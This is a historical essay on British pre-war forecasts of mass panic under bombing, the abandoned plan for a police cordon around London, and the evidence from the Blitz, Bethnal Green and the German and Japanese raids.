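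The discussions involved the War Office, the Home Office and the Commissioner, and continued until the Munich crisis of September 1938. The Commissioner wanted the 17,000 regular soldiers as well as 20,000 reserve constables, whom the police would have to recruit. *The Expected Consequences* gives the combined force's task as controlling the exodus from London and preventing panic at stations, at the entrances to the Underground and at "certain provincial centres". If 3.5 million people had left, there would have been one man for about every 95 of them, before allowing for shifts.

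The Commissioner had a reasonable case even if nobody panicked. The railways and the London Passenger Transport Board later estimated that together they could take 100,000 people an hour out of the capital, according to *Civilians in Wartime*, a news agency report of October 1938. At that rate, moving 3.5 million people would take 35 hours without a pause. Most would have had to wait, many in or near the stations, and perhaps during air raids. Dense crowds can be deadly even without panic, so somebody would have had to manage the queues. That is a reason to put marshals at stations, but not to stop people from leaving.

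In a letter, the War Office compared the work with what the Army had done "in aid of the civil authorities" after the 1935 earthquake at Quetta, in British India. (Titmuss's text dates the letter to December 1937. What appears to be the matching entry in his list of sources is dated 1 December 1939, which must be a slip, as the talks had ended by then.) In March 1939, when the Ministry of Health was planning relief for people driven from their homes by air raids, it asked the India Office to recommend someone with experience in the "management" of large masses of people, and a retired Inspector-General of Police joined the committee.

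Ministers told Parliament about the Army's new role only in general terms. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the Secretary of State for War, presented the Army's budget on 10 March 1938, three months into the talks. He ranked internal security second among the Army's home defence tasks, after air defence and before coast defence, and said that air raid precautions had widened the scope of internal security. According to Hansard, he said all troops at home would practise helping civilians. In this part of the speech he mentioned neither the Commissioner's request nor panic.

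### The Anderson committee

In May 1938, while these talks continued, the government appointed four members of Parliament, under Sir John Anderson, to review all aspects of evacuation. They examined 57 witnesses and reported on 26 July. Hoare accepted their main principles two days later. One was that evacuation should not be compulsory, except where the government had to clear a limited area for military or other special reasons.

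That rule protected people who wanted to stay. Another passage of the report, which Titmuss quotes in *Preparations*, concerns people who wanted to leave and bears more directly on the cordon. The committee assumed that ministers "would not normally attempt forcibly to restrain" people who wanted to leave a danger zone. It did not think anyone could stop a really determined mass of people, "even if it were desirable". It expected most essential workers to stay at their jobs from a sense of duty, and the government to urge them to do so. This dealt with the people whose position the 1934 plan had left unclear.

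The passage states an assumption rather than a prohibition, and the word "normally" leaves room for exceptions. The committee's objection to holding people in was practical. It did not say that doing so would be wrong, and a government with a large enough police force might have thought it could overcome the objection. But the evacuation scheme that the government carried out in 1939 was based on the report and relied on persuasion.

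### Troops at the stations

The Munich crisis came before officials had turned these principles into a working plan. Later in September 1938 the Home Office hurriedly arranged for anyone to be able to board a train at certain London stations and leave for some other part of the country. Officials held what Titmuss calls "hasty discussions" about bringing regular troops into London to keep order and prevent panic if the government announced these arrangements. So they feared how people would react to the offer of evacuation as well as to the bombs. The government cancelled the evacuation at the last moment.

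The ARP Department reported afterwards that it had planned no restrictions on anyone who wished to leave, beyond the capacity of the trains. Its head, Wilfrid Eady, later told an audience of officers that the plan was really a way of getting refugees out of London and finding them somewhere to sleep that night, not an evacuation scheme, and that it would "only just about" have coped. So in the most serious emergency before the war, officials intended to let people out, possibly with soldiers watching the platforms.

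The Commissioner had apparently not got the men he had asked for by then, since Titmuss mentions official concern that autumn about the "inadequate number of troops and policemen in London". *Authority for additional staff during emergency* (1938), a Metropolitan Police file in The National Archives, shows by its title that the force needed permission for extra staff in September, though these could as easily have been clerks as constables. Titmuss records no decision on the request for 17,000 soldiers.

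The idea of using troops to calm civilians nevertheless survived. The Army Council, which ran the Army, instructed its generals that the troops' "initial preoccupation" would be "to sustain public morale". It wanted the public to know that disciplined soldiers were ready to help. In February 1939 an MP, Lieutenant-Colonel Macnamara, asked whether the Army would serve as special constables when war broke out and whether this might interfere with its training. Sir Victor Warrender, replying for the War Office, answered no to both, but said that helping in an air attack would be one of the troops' normal duties (Hansard, 1939).

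Eight weeks later, on 26 April, the War Office told the generals that the Army's primary role in this work would be to restore order. It asked them to pay particular attention to marching and carrying out orders, because the presence of troops would help to prevent panic. Warrender's answer was still narrowly correct, since a soldier helping the police does not become a constable, but this distinction might not have reassured Macnamara.

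The War Office's example of hungry people rushing the soup kitchens also shows how much the thinking had changed since 1931. The imagined crowd has already left the built-up districts and is camping on open land in the suburbs. The soldiers would organise food queues, and nothing in the example suggests that they would send anyone back.

### Why the plans lapsed

The police were too few for either plan. They already faced many new duties in wartime. They needed 20,000 reserves and 17,000 soldiers to manage stations and other crowded places, so they could hardly have manned a cordon around London as well.

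The Army did not want the work because it thought its job was to fight the enemy. Titmuss links this reluctance to a decision in about 1933 to abandon the idea of putting civil defence workers under military control. He concludes in *The Expected Consequences* that the government would have to stiffen the people's discipline without soldiers. This goes too far. Officials had given up military command of first-aid parties and similar services, but his own account of the 1937–38 talks and the 1939 instructions shows that they still expected soldiers to help with crowds.

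Responsibility for evacuation also moved in November 1938 from the Home Office to the health departments, which had no police forces to direct. The Home Office had taken charge partly because officials regarded evacuation as a problem of morale and public order. After Munich, the Ministry of Health and the Board of Education argued that looking after refugees was mainly a matter of housing, schooling, health and poor relief.

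In August 1939 the government considered stopping some people from leaving because families who made their own arrangements were taking rooms it wanted for nearly four million evacuees, most of them mothers and children. This concern had nothing to do with panic. The government decided it could not prohibit private departures and appealed to people not to upset its plans.

None of this shows that officials had stopped expecting panic. The War Office was still preparing for it in late April 1939, little more than four months before the war. Officials let the cordon plan lapse, and their recorded reasons concern manpower and practicability much more than doubts about the forecast. Because the cordon was never tried, nobody knows whether it would have prevented crushes on the roads and at the stations or caused worse ones at the barriers, or how many people would have died because the police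 had kept them in London.

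## What Londoners did under bombing

German air attacks killed 60,595 civilians in Britain during the Second World War, about a tenth of the number that the Committee of Imperial Defence had expected to die in sixty days. Jones puts the total killed or seriously injured at 146,777, including 80,397 in the London region. Even in Plymouth and Coventry, which had the highest death rates, the raids killed only about one resident in 200. The forecasts also greatly overestimated breakdown and flight.

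| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 600,000 in sixty days | 60,595 in the whole war |
| Psychiatric casualties | Three for every physical casualty | One in twenty of all air-raid casualties, by early 1941 |
| Departures from London | Three or four million people in flight | A net loss of 914,000 people in the year to mid-1941 |

The attack was much lighter than the planners had expected and did not include gas, which largely explains the low number of deaths. This does not show how the people who were bombed behaved.

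### Psychiatric casualties

The psychiatrists of 1938 had forecast a ratio of psychiatric to physical casualties, so a smaller number of physical casualties does not by itself excuse their error. In February 1941 the Ministry of Health reported that nervous shock made up only 5 per cent of air-raid casualties, and that most of these patients recovered within two weeks. Mackay reports that in December 1940 the special psychiatric hospitals admitted only 25 civilians in London, and three in the rest of England, with neuroses due to air raids, and that the number fell in January. Outpatient clinics saw fewer such cases in 1940 than in 1939, and the government closed the special clinics it had prepared around London.

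Titmuss, in *Argument of Strain*, found no evidence up to the end of 1948 of any dramatic rise in neurosis or mental disorder. He also found that the suicide rate among women in 1941 was 20 per cent below its average for 1934–38. He used the figures for women because recruitment to the forces distorted those for men. But suicide usually falls in wartime, and between 1915 and 1918 it fell even in neutral Sweden and Switzerland. Convictions for drunkenness in England and Wales dropped from 51,012 in 1939 to 38,680 in 1941 and 19,368 in 1945. The bombing can hardly explain all of this drop either, because the steepest fall came in 1942, after the worst raids had ended, and by then the forces had taken many of the young men who might otherwise have been convicted. These figures would be surprising if public order had collapsed, but they are weak evidence of how frightened people were.

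Some observers thought at the time that doctors were missing a lot of illness. Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social research organisation Mass-Observation, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* in April 1941 about people who took to their beds after heavy raids and stayed there for weeks. They did not tremble, have hysterics or call a doctor. *War Neurosis and Civilian Mental Health in Britain* (Croft, 2016) shows that others shared Harrisson's view. The psychoanalyst Edward Glover, who had given the BBC talk on wartime fears, now complained that a "no neurosis myth" had replaced the pre-war myth of mass neurosis.

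Croft's main argument is about what counted as a case. The government did not want to pay pensions for shock on the scale it had after the First World War, so its compensation scheme required a physical injury. Burney describes a railway guard who suffered from shock after bombs fell near his brake-van. The ministry refused him payment because the nearest bomb had exploded 350 yards away. Officials instructed doctors to regard emotional shock after a raid as normal and temporary, and to send the patient home quickly. Mental hospitals had to clear a quarter of their beds for the emergency services and the armed forces, so their admissions partly reflected how much room they had.

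The same problem affects one of the largest surveys. The psychiatrist C. P. Blacker collected more than 28,000 clinic cases from 1940–42, and the clinics connected only about 3 per cent of them with air raids. According to Croft, Blacker had told the clinics to count only patients with verifiable proof of direct involvement in a raid. A woman worn down by months of sirens and a neighbour's death would probably not have qualified.

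When investigators went to people's homes, they found much more distress. Social workers in Bristol interviewed 119 people in two streets a month after heavy raids. Nearly 30 per cent had symptoms that the interviewers attributed directly to anxiety, and half of these had physical complaints such as asthma and stomach trouble. Most interviewees had not seen their family doctor. The sample was small and the streets were badly hit, so the 30 per cent figure can't be applied to the whole country, but the survey suggests that 28 hospital admissions were a very poor measure of the suffering. Titmuss also cites somewhat harder evidence of physical effects, from a wartime study in which perforated ulcers became more common when more bombs fell.

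Durodie and colleagues re-examined the medical literature in 2004 and found little evidence that admissions for formal mental illness had risen appreciably. They left open whether bombing had increased disorders such as indigestion without an ulcer, or "effort syndrome", whose symptoms resemble heart disease. They explain the low number of admissions partly by the fact that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital, whereas a soldier who broke down might get away from the front. Croft objects that the team took the reports of wartime psychiatrists too much at face value and treated mental health and morale as the same thing.

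The objection has force. A major report by the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis found no significant increase in psychiatric illness, but Jones points out that its purpose was to convince the US government that Britain had not lost its resolve. Lewis himself warned a year later that "the evil harvest may be reaped afterwards". Still, Croft does not claim that the authorities concealed a huge number of psychiatric casualties, and the hidden illnesses in dispute are not panic. Someone who stays in bed for three weeks may be very ill, but is not panicking. If Harrisson and Croft are right, the psychiatrists of 1938 were less wrong about neurosis than the official figures suggest, but that does not support the forecast of mass panic.

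### Staying at work and trekking out at night

Work attendance is a more direct test of the "moral collapse" that the ARP committee of 1924 had feared. The Ministry of Home Security's research department studied absence from work in many raided areas, including Bootle, near Liverpool, and Clydebank, near Glasgow. It found that absence for personal reasons was closely related to house damage, and that no other factor was important. Workers who lost their homes for good missed about six days on average. Titmuss thought this was a reasonable time to find somewhere to live and reunite the family.

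If panic had kept large numbers of people away from work, workers with intact homes should have stayed away too. Evidently, too few did so for the department to detect. A doctor in a suburb of Bristol estimated absence at 15 per cent or more after severe bombing, but this was one man's estimate, and at 15 per cent most workers would still have turned up. Most people needed their wages, so their attendance does not prove that they were calm, but it is not what the committee had predicted.

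Officials worried most about trekking, in which people left a bombed town each evening to sleep elsewhere and came back by day. Some thousands of East Enders went out to Epping Forest in the first week of the London raids, and people later trekked from Coventry, Southampton, Plymouth, Hull and Merseyside. In April 1941 the Ministry of Information said that up to a tenth of the population had a weak mental constitution, and that such people responded to danger with either "a cowardly retreat" or a breakdown.

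The ministry's theory does not fit the evidence on work. Trekkers lost no more working time than people who slept at home, unless their houses were seriously damaged. The Chief Constable of Lancashire watched people coming out of Liverpool in 1941 and saw nothing resembling panic. He thought them "quite cheerful and good humoured", though they were determined to spend the night out of danger.

In Bristol, more than 3,000 trekkers walked four or five miles each night to a tunnel outside the city, where many of them slept on damp earth. Croft reports a survey of 50 of their families, chosen at random, with 172 members. In 82 per cent of the families, at least one person had marked nervous symptoms. This is weaker support for the ministry than it might seem, because the bombing seems to have caused most of the symptoms. Only four of the 172 people had a history of mental illness or "nerves"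 before the war, and almost every family had lost its home or had it damaged. Most of the nervous people also improved by leaving the city at night. In the tunnel they slept better, ate more and put on weight.

The anatomist Solly Zuckerman reached a similar conclusion about Hull, where about 900 randomly chosen workers gave interviews in the winter of 1941–42. His report, written with the physicist J. D. Bernal, found no panic in Hull or Birmingham and no measurable effect on health, and described trekking as "a considered response to the situation". The Ministry of Pensions, however, believed that "enquiries into neuroses breed neuroses", and Burney shows that Zuckerman planned from the start to avoid giving the impression that raids naturally produced them. His team concentrated on outward behaviour and avoided asking people how afraid they were. The survey is therefore a doubtful guide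 to distress, but it should have been quite good at detecting panic.

### How many people used the shelters

Before the war the government had feared that people who went into deep shelters would refuse to come out. In fact most Londoners never used a public shelter at night. The proportion who slept in one, or in an Underground station, peaked at about one in seven in September and October 1940. Titmuss gives the position in November, when inner London had about 3.2 million people:

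- 4 per cent were in Underground stations.
- 9 per cent were in other public shelters, which were only about 40 per cent full.
- 27 per cent were in household shelters, such as the small steel Anderson shelters that families put up in their gardens.
- The remaining 60 per cent or so were in their homes.

Those who did go underground gave little trouble. Mackay reports that they left when staff told them to, without any need for the police, and that hardly anyone remained in the few large stations that stayed open all day.

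The low figures are only partly good news. In December 1940 a survey of several south London boroughs found that only about half of the people with a shelter within very easy reach had used it during raids, although they had plenty of time to get there after the warning. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that full use of these shelters would have halved the number killed and seriously injured among people exposed to 250-kilogram bombs. By the following April, an official survey of Islington and Southwark reported that people took very little notice of the sirens unless they could also hear noise. People who were not frightened enough to take shelter, or were too tired to get out of bed, were by then a more serious problem in London than the excessive fear planners had worried about.

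### Who left London, and when

The largest departures took place before the bombing. The 150,000 people who went to Wales during the Munich crisis are the best evidence for the expected flight, since they left without any official scheme. But even if all of them had come from London and its surroundings, which is unlikely, they would have been less than 2% of that area's population.

In September 1939, about one and a half million people across all the evacuation areas left under the government's scheme. The government had sought rooms for nearly four million, so well over half of those it wanted to move either stayed at home or made their own arrangements. Half of the evacuees had returned to the cities within three months, as Mackay (2003) notes in *Civilian Morale in Britain During the Second World War*. Including private departures, Greater London had lost 1,444,000 people, or 17 per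 cent of its population, by the end of September.

Between mid-1940 and mid-1941, the year of the heavy raids, London lost 914,000 people, or 12 per cent. More than half a million fewer people left during the bombing than when it was only expected. Other cities showed the same pattern, in some cases much more strongly. Manchester and Salford lost 123,700 people in 1939 and 13,900 in 1940–41, when Leeds gained 16,400.

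Titmuss believed the true gap for London was even wider, because the later figure includes workers who moved with their factories and the earlier one leaves out people who had left and returned before the end of September. He also recognized that the comparison might be skewed, since the most nervous Londoners might have left in 1939 and stayed away, leaving those who faced the raids unusually hard to frighten. He thought the group that stayed away was fairly small, because so many evacuees had returned, but admitted that much of this was supposition.

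Mackay thinks it probable that the minority who really panicked in the Blitz left after the first raids, and that those who stayed were more adaptable. If so, the later months were calm partly because frightened people had been free to leave. That calm would then be weaker evidence of what would have happened inside a cordon.

Parents were very reluctant to send their children away. In November 1940 the London County Council sent visitors to about 151,000 households to persuade them. Only 5 per cent said they would send the children, and another 14 per cent promised that mothers and children would go together, though many of these never went. Thirteen per cent had tried evacuation before and disliked it too much to go again. The other 68 per cent said they would not or could not leave. Almost as many children came back to London that month as left, at a time when there were raids nearly every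 night.

### Reports of panic and the dispute over morale

Observers did report panic, most of all in Coventry after the great raid of 14 November 1940. Mass-Observation's investigators saw more hysteria and terror there in a day than in all areas together over the previous two months. Women screamed, fainted in the street and attacked a fireman. As evening came there were "several signs of suppressed panic", and in two cases people fought to get into cars that they thought would take them into the country. Such fighting is panic by almost any definition. The Ministry of Information's Home Intelligence staff confirmed the general picture of depression and open signs of hysteria.

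None of this lasted long. The same Home Intelligence report noted that a fine morning had improved the atmosphere, and the Ministry of Health found that Coventry had no more neurotic outpatients than usual after the raid. General Raymond Lee, the US military attaché, visited on 1 December and found the undamaged factories working at full speed. He admired the British, which is a reason to trust his general praise somewhat less, but he could hardly have been mistaken about whether factories were running.

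In London, too, the first reports described screaming and quarrelling in the shelters, and pushing and scrambling to get out when a raid ended. By 12 September, less than a week into the bombing, Mass-Observation found people more cheerful and beginning to settle into a routine. The government had secretly put a battalion of the Grenadier Guards on standby at Wanstead, on the edge of the East End, to help the police keep order. Mackay records that it stood them down in April 1941 without using them.

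Other reports describe low morale more than panic. Investigators heard people in Liverpool arguing for immediate surrender, and people in Bristol talked of a negotiated peace. Some people accused Jews of taking the best shelters, and some looted bombed houses. A Home Intelligence report on Portsmouth in May 1941 quoted a local saying: "The spirit of the people is unbroken, but their nerve has gone." Defeatism, at least, does not seem to have spread far. Mass-Observation never found more than one person in twelve wanting a negotiated peace or some other immediate end to the war.

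Historians have disagreed about how much weight to give such reports. For about twenty years after the war, most accepted Titmuss's picture of a resilient public. Angus Calder challenged it in *The People's War* (1969), which described panic and defeatism after big raids, as well as looting, strikes and black-market dealing. In a later book he found "widespread fear and paranoia bordering on panic" in the Britain of 1940. Clive Ponting went further in 1990, arguing that the "Blitz spirit" owed more to propaganda and a censored press than to reality.

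The critics concede more than these phrases suggest. In 1969 Calder thought that morale had been shaken at times but had held in the end. Harrisson, though angry at the authorities, concluded in a 1976 book that when the raids reduced people's capacity to endure, the effect lasted no more than days at a time. Even Ponting admitted that morale did not crack, and said that people had had no alternative but to carry on. Mackay accuses Ponting of using evidence selectively, because he reported the rise in crime but left out the surge in volunteering and the fall in days lost to strikes. Mackay thinks the critics have shown that a minority behaved badly and that the traditional account therefore needs qualifying, but that they have not overturned it.

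Little dispute remains about panic itself. In *Public Panic and Morale*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2006) reviewed restricted government investigations and intelligence reports, as well as published medical work. They concluded that panic was rare and arose in defined circumstances, and that morale rose and fell with the intensity of the attacks, how well prepared people were, and how they thought the war was going. The phrase "bordering on panic" is compatible with that conclusion if few people actually panicked.

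The sources for this have serious weaknesses. Newspapers could not print casualty figures or name many of the bombed towns, and people who wrote letters abroad knew that a censor would read them. Mass-Observation's investigators sometimes suspected that people were hiding their fear because they thought admitting it would let others down. Home Intelligence was part of the ministry responsible for propaganda, although its reports were for officials and not for publication. Mass-Observation depended on commissions from the same ministry, which gave it a reason to err in the other direction by describing morale as fragile and in need of further study.

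Officials could also read almost anything as a sign of good or bad morale. When few people in Liverpool were carrying gas masks in January 1941, Home Office intelligence officers took this as evidence of confidence, according to Jones. People might equally have left their masks at home out of fatalism, or because they disliked carrying them. The counts of people at work, in shelters and living in London have errors too, but they are much better evidence because they do not depend on people admitting that they were afraid.

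### The crush at Bethnal Green

The deadliest incident that might have been a panic came nearly two years after the Blitz. On 3 March 1943, 173 people died in a crush on the stairs of the Underground shelter at Bethnal Green, in the East End. More people died there than at any other shelter in Britain during the war, including those that took direct hits.

Laurence Dunne, a London magistrate, examined 80 witnesses in private and reported within weeks. According to extracts in The National Archives' *Bethnal Green Tube Shelter Inquiry Report*, he found that the "main and proximate cause" was a forward surge by some 350 to 400 people at the entrance after a salvo of British anti-aircraft rockets alarmed them. He listed the public's imperfect knowledge of such devices among the contributory causes. People also knew that recent German tactics left them little time to reach cover. "Panic is not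 perhaps the right word", Dunne wrote, but the crowd still outside was "out of hand and frantic with nervousness, confusion and worry".

The government kept the report secret. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, told the Commons only that the accident was due to a "fortuitous combination of circumstances" (Hansard (1943)) and that Dunne had dismissed rumours of a "Jewish panic" and of a plot by fascists or criminals (The National Archives, *Bringing the Bethnal Green disaster to light*). Ministers feared that if the Germans learned how the crowd had reacted, they would send more small raids to cause the same thing elsewhere. In at least this case, the government suppressed evidence of panic, so published wartime accounts may understate it.

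The secrecy led to a legal dispute about the cause. A claim for damages succeeded in the High Court and again on appeal, where the Master of the Rolls, the senior judge, remarked that the ministry "knew perfectly well that there was no panic". Morrison released the report in January 1945 and defended himself in a statement, which Sir John Anderson read to the Commons because Morrison was ill. Morrison's defence was that he had been given the finding that people had "lost their self-control at a particularly unfortunate place and time" (Hansard (1945)).

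The stairway itself mattered a good deal. In August 1941 the borough council had proposed replacing the wooden hoardings around it with brick. Dunne criticised how regional officials handled the proposal, though he did not suggest that the work would have prevented the accident. A later article, *The Bethnal Green Shelter Disaster*, rejects the claim that panic was the main cause and argues that the event was far more complicated.

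People at the top of the staircase may not have known that others had fallen at the bottom, but Dunne's words "frantic" and "out of hand" suggest that some of them had stopped caring whom they pushed. Bethnal Green therefore seems a probable case of panic among a few hundred people, though the bad entrance caused much of the harm.

The case supports the third premise of the panic argument more than the second. Nearly half the people in the surge died, which shows how much harm a brief loss of control can do in the wrong place. The case does not show that many ordinary people will panic, since Londoners had by then gone into shelters on hundreds of nights without anything comparable. Mass panic never came, so we cannot tell from the Blitz how many people it would have killed, and the planners may have been right that the number would be large.

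The 173 deaths in the crush at Bethnal Green were about 0.6 per cent of the 29,890 that London suffered from air attack during the war. More people probably died because they did not use the shelters. Nearly 10,000 Londoners died in the first eleven weeks of the Blitz, and if fuller use of shelters would have saved even one in fifty of them, it would have saved more than 173 lives.

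## Whether the Blitz was a fair test of the forecast

The planners forecast that large numbers of Londoners would panic if an attack of a certain size came. The attack came a year later than they expected and was much smaller, so a defender of the planners can argue that the Blitz never tested their forecast. Titmuss partly agrees, writing in *The Expected Consequences* that after an earlier and heavier attack the planners' anxiety about morale "might not have been refuted so emphatically".

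How good this defence is depends on which forecast one means, because the attack that planners expected grew enormously between 1924 and 1939.

### The expected attack and the actual one

By March 1939 the Air Ministry expected an average of 700 tons of bombs a day for the first fortnight, or 9,800 tons in all. *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, an appendix to Titmuss's history, estimates that about 8,200 metric tons fell on the London region in 1940 and 1941. Even if all of it fell during the eight months of the Blitz, the average was only about 33 tons a day, a twentieth of the 644 tons a day the Air Staff had estimated in 1937.

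The British tonnage figure is unreliable. Until September 1941 the official bomb census covered only selected areas, so officials estimated how many German bombers had come and multiplied by an assumed load. Air Chief Marshal Dowding admitted in his despatch on the Battle of Britain that radar estimates of the numbers had sometimes been wrong by three or four hundred per cent. For seven heavy raids, the Germans claimed 2.7 times the tonnage that the British calculated. But multiplying the British figure for London by 2.7 gives about 22,000 tons, or 90 tons a day, still only a seventh of the forecast 644.

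The worst nights were much closer to the forecast. On 10–11 May 1941, bombers dropped more than 700 tons of high explosive and 80 tons of incendiaries on London and killed over 1,300 people, according to Historic England. That tonnage matched an average day of the expected attack, but only for one night. No day's bombing reached the 3,500 tons that planners had allowed for on the first day. The most the Germans ever claimed for one day was 1,184 tons, according to Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress*. The actual first day, 7 September 1940, killed 430 people and injured 1,600, according to the London Museum's *London's Blitz*, while the planners' figures had implied 175,000 casualties.

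Each ton of bombs also caused fewer casualties than the planners had assumed. Titmuss puts the rate in London and other large cities at 15 to 20 per ton, against forecasts of 50 to 72. He thinks this error inflated the casualty forecast more than the exaggerated tonnage did. For the country as a whole he seems to be right, since about 57,000 tons fell on Britain by the end of 1941, well above the 36,000 tons implied by the forecast for sixty days. But the Germans spread those bombs over many months and many towns. Air attack killed 29,890 Londoners during the war, about 0.3 per cent of the nine million people in and around the city. If half of the 600,000 expected deaths had been in London, the attack would have killed about 3.3 per cent of them within two months.

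The Germans also dropped no gas, although in 1938 the ARP Department had assumed that it might make up a quarter of the bomb load. The Blitz therefore cannot show how Londoners would have behaved in a gas attack.

All this helps to excuse the forecasts of 1937–39 much more than the earlier ones. The 1931 committee that suggested the cordon had in mind an attack of 100 tons in the first twenty-four hours, declining after that, according to *The Expected Attack*. In the Blitz London received about five times the 1,575 tons estimated in 1924, and on the worst nights several times 100 tons. The average of 33 tons a day was somewhat below the 50 that the Air Staff had expected in 1924, but the bombing went on for eight months. The Blitz was therefore a reasonable test of the fears that first led to the idea of a cordon.

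### People who had already left

The suspicion that the most nervous Londoners had left in 1939 and stayed away is hard to check. Titmuss had no records of how frightened people were before the war, so he could not compare on that basis those who stayed away with those who returned.

There is some evidence for the effect in other countries. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) concluded that people with poor morale tended to leave heavily bombed cities after the early raids. It based this partly on the finding that morale among those who remained was no worse than in less heavily bombed towns. The Survey found a similar tendency among evacuees in Japan.

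Probably too few people were away from London to explain why the forecast panic did not happen there. If half of the 1,444,000 people who had left Greater London by the end of September 1939 were still away a year later, about 720,000 were absent. Churchill had expected at least three million to flee, more than four times as many. Many of those who left were children, or mothers travelling with children, whom the government had chosen for their age or family circumstances and not because they were nervous. Their absence may well have made London calmer, but it could have hidden a mass panic only if a very large share of them would have panicked.

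### A year to get ready

The delay gave the authorities time to build shelters and the public time to get used to the idea of bombing. The best way to test whether this mattered would be to compare similar towns that had different amounts of warning. Britain offers only rough comparisons, such as the first nights of the Blitz in London and the great raid on Coventry. In both places the early hysteria soon passed, which suggests that people need a little time to adapt. An opening attack of 3,500 tons would not have given them that time. This is a good argument in the planners' favour, though it rests on very few cases.

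The argument that the public services were ready is weaker, because they had prepared for the wrong problem. They expected enormous numbers of dead and wounded and gave little thought to people who would survive but lose their homes. *Arithmetic of Stress* estimates that a ton of high explosive on a large city made eighty people homeless temporarily and another thirty-five permanently. By June 1941 about 2,250,000 people had been homeless at some point. Titmuss says the scale of this surprised the authorities. If public calm had depended on good preparation, it should have broken down among people who had just lost their homes and found that the authorities had planned little for them.

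Nor did a year of waiting necessarily prepare people's minds. Nothing happened for months, and the London Museum says that many Londoners relaxed.

### Whether the forecasts defeated themselves

If officials forecast panic and take precautions, the precautions may be why no panic follows. Unlike the argument about delay, this one implies that the forecasters deserve credit for the outcome. It is hard to refute because both panic and calm can be taken as evidence that the planners were right. To test it, one has to ask whether a particular precaution prevented panic.

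The measures aimed most directly at panic can't have had much effect. The police never formed a cordon, the Guards battalion at Wanstead stood by unused, and the government closed the special psychiatric clinics for lack of patients. Voluntary evacuation is much more likely to have helped prevent panic. Fear of a stampede had helped to produce it, and in *Argument of Strain* Titmuss calls evacuation, shelters and trekking "safety-valves". He thinks that knowing they could leave helped even the majority who stayed. This is plausible, but he offers it as a tentative interpretation and has no comparison with a city whose people could not leave.

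Precautions must also have saved lives, although it is hard to say how many. The rate of 15 to 20 casualties per ton was almost the same as the 17.2 that the Home Office had recorded for Barcelona, which had shelters but not Britain's long official planning. The German tonnage was a twentieth of the forecast, but British precautions did not cause that reduction. They may conceivably have helped to deter gas attacks, since Britain had made 19.5 million gas-mask containers by the end of 1937 and Titmuss supposes that the Germans knew how far its preparations had gone. Even if the gas masks did deter such attacks, the forecast of panic would remain untested.

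### German cities under heavier bombing

In late July 1943 British bombers started a firestorm in Hamburg that killed tens of thousands of people. On 11 August an official in Würzburg, far to the south, reported that evacuees from Hamburg had found lodgings in the area and that eyewitnesses spoke of half a million dead. The Strategic Bombing Survey, which quotes his report, put the number of civilians killed by bombing in all of Germany during the entire war at 305,000. People left Hamburg in large numbers and wild rumours spread, but neither fact shows that people abandoned or trampled one another on the way out. According to the survey, German evacuations were more or less orderly until late 1943 and became chaotic in 1944.

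The survey's main evidence on morale came from 3,711 interviews in 34 German towns in June and July 1945. Investigators grouped the towns by the weight of bombs dropped on them. The heavily bombed group averaged 30,000 tons per town, the medium group about 6,000 and the lightly bombed group about 500, and some towns had not been bombed. London's 8,200 tons would put it in the medium group, but it was far larger than any of these towns, so it received fewer bombs for its size. One questionnaire asked bombed people directly about raids, and a second left bombing until near the end so that it would not influence the earlier answers.

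Bombing clearly lowered morale, but morale did not keep falling as the tonnage rose. On the second questionnaire, the share of people who said they had been willing to accept unconditional surrender was 51 per cent in unbombed towns, 54 per cent in lightly bombed towns, and 59 per cent in both medium and heavily bombed towns. An index that combined many answers showed high morale in 51 per cent of people under light bombing, 42 per cent under medium and 44 per cent under heavy.

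This makes it harder to argue that a Blitz several times heavier would have had a completely different effect. The levelling-off may be partly an illusion, though, if the people with the lowest morale had moved away. The investigators also thought that the heaviest raids made people apathetic and so easier for the regime to control. Most German towns went through years of war before the heaviest bombing, so their experience cannot show what a sudden attack on that scale would have done in the first week.

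The survey mostly measured fear and a wish to surrender, and very little panic. Fear was severe or lasting for more than a third of the people who described a big raid. The wish to surrender may have been a sensible judgement about a lost war. Workers in heavily bombed towns missed an average of 24 days in 1944, compared with 17 in unbombed towns, and the investigators attributed part of the difference to the physical effects of the raids. The extra week of absence was a real loss of production, but it was far from the "moral collapse" that British planners had feared.

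The German evidence has two further weaknesses. The investigators asked much more about opinions and feelings than about how people treated one another during a raid, so they could easily have missed brief panics. The Nazi state also punished dissent harshly, and in 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one adult in every 1,200 for a political or religious offence. Such terror can keep people at work and stop them from protesting, but it is much less likely to stop someone from pushing past a neighbour in a burning street. It therefore explains the lack of revolt better than it would explain a lack of panic.

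### Japanese cities in 1945

The bombing of Japan came closest to the attack that the British had imagined. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, 334 American bombers dropped 1,665 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo. In the ten days from 9 to 18 March they dropped 9,365 tons, mainly on Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe, according to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947). That is more than London received in the Blitz, even if the tons are American short tons, which would make the total about 8,500 metric tons. The survey's summary report on the Pacific war (1946) gives about 185,000 casualties for the Tokyo raid of 9–10 March alone, slightly more than the British forecast for the first day of war.

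| | Forecast for London, 1939 | London, 1940–41 | Mainly four Japanese cities, 9–18 March 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 9,800 in fourteen days | 8,200 in about eight months | 9,365 in ten days |
| Average per day | 700 | 33 | 937 |
| Casualties per ton | 50–72 | 15–20 | 111 in the first Tokyo raid |

So what the British planners imagined was possible, even if they misjudged what the German air force could do to London. Japan's experience also answers part of the argument about preparation. Its shelters were poor, and an official of the Home Ministry's police bureau said that the government gave up on air-raid protection after the March raid and decided it was best for people to flee.

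In November and December 1945 the survey's Japanese-speaking staff interviewed about 3,150 civilians. When asked about their experience of bombing, most people described fright, and one in ten described confusion or paralysis. 45 per cent ran to a shelter or took their families to one, 18 per cent fought fires, and 5 per cent left town immediately after the raid. The investigators counted running to shelter as a disruption of normal behaviour, because the authorities had wanted civilians to fight the fires. But running from a fire you can't put out isn't panic, especially if you take your family with you.

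A few accounts describe something closer to panic. One young woman stumbled into a shelter while her child's kimono was burning, and the people inside kept shouting at her to get out. They may have cared only about themselves, or feared that the flames would spread and kill everybody. After the March raid on Tokyo, people found bodies piled on the bridges. Fire had surrounded the district and cut off escape, which is enough to explain the piles without a stampede.

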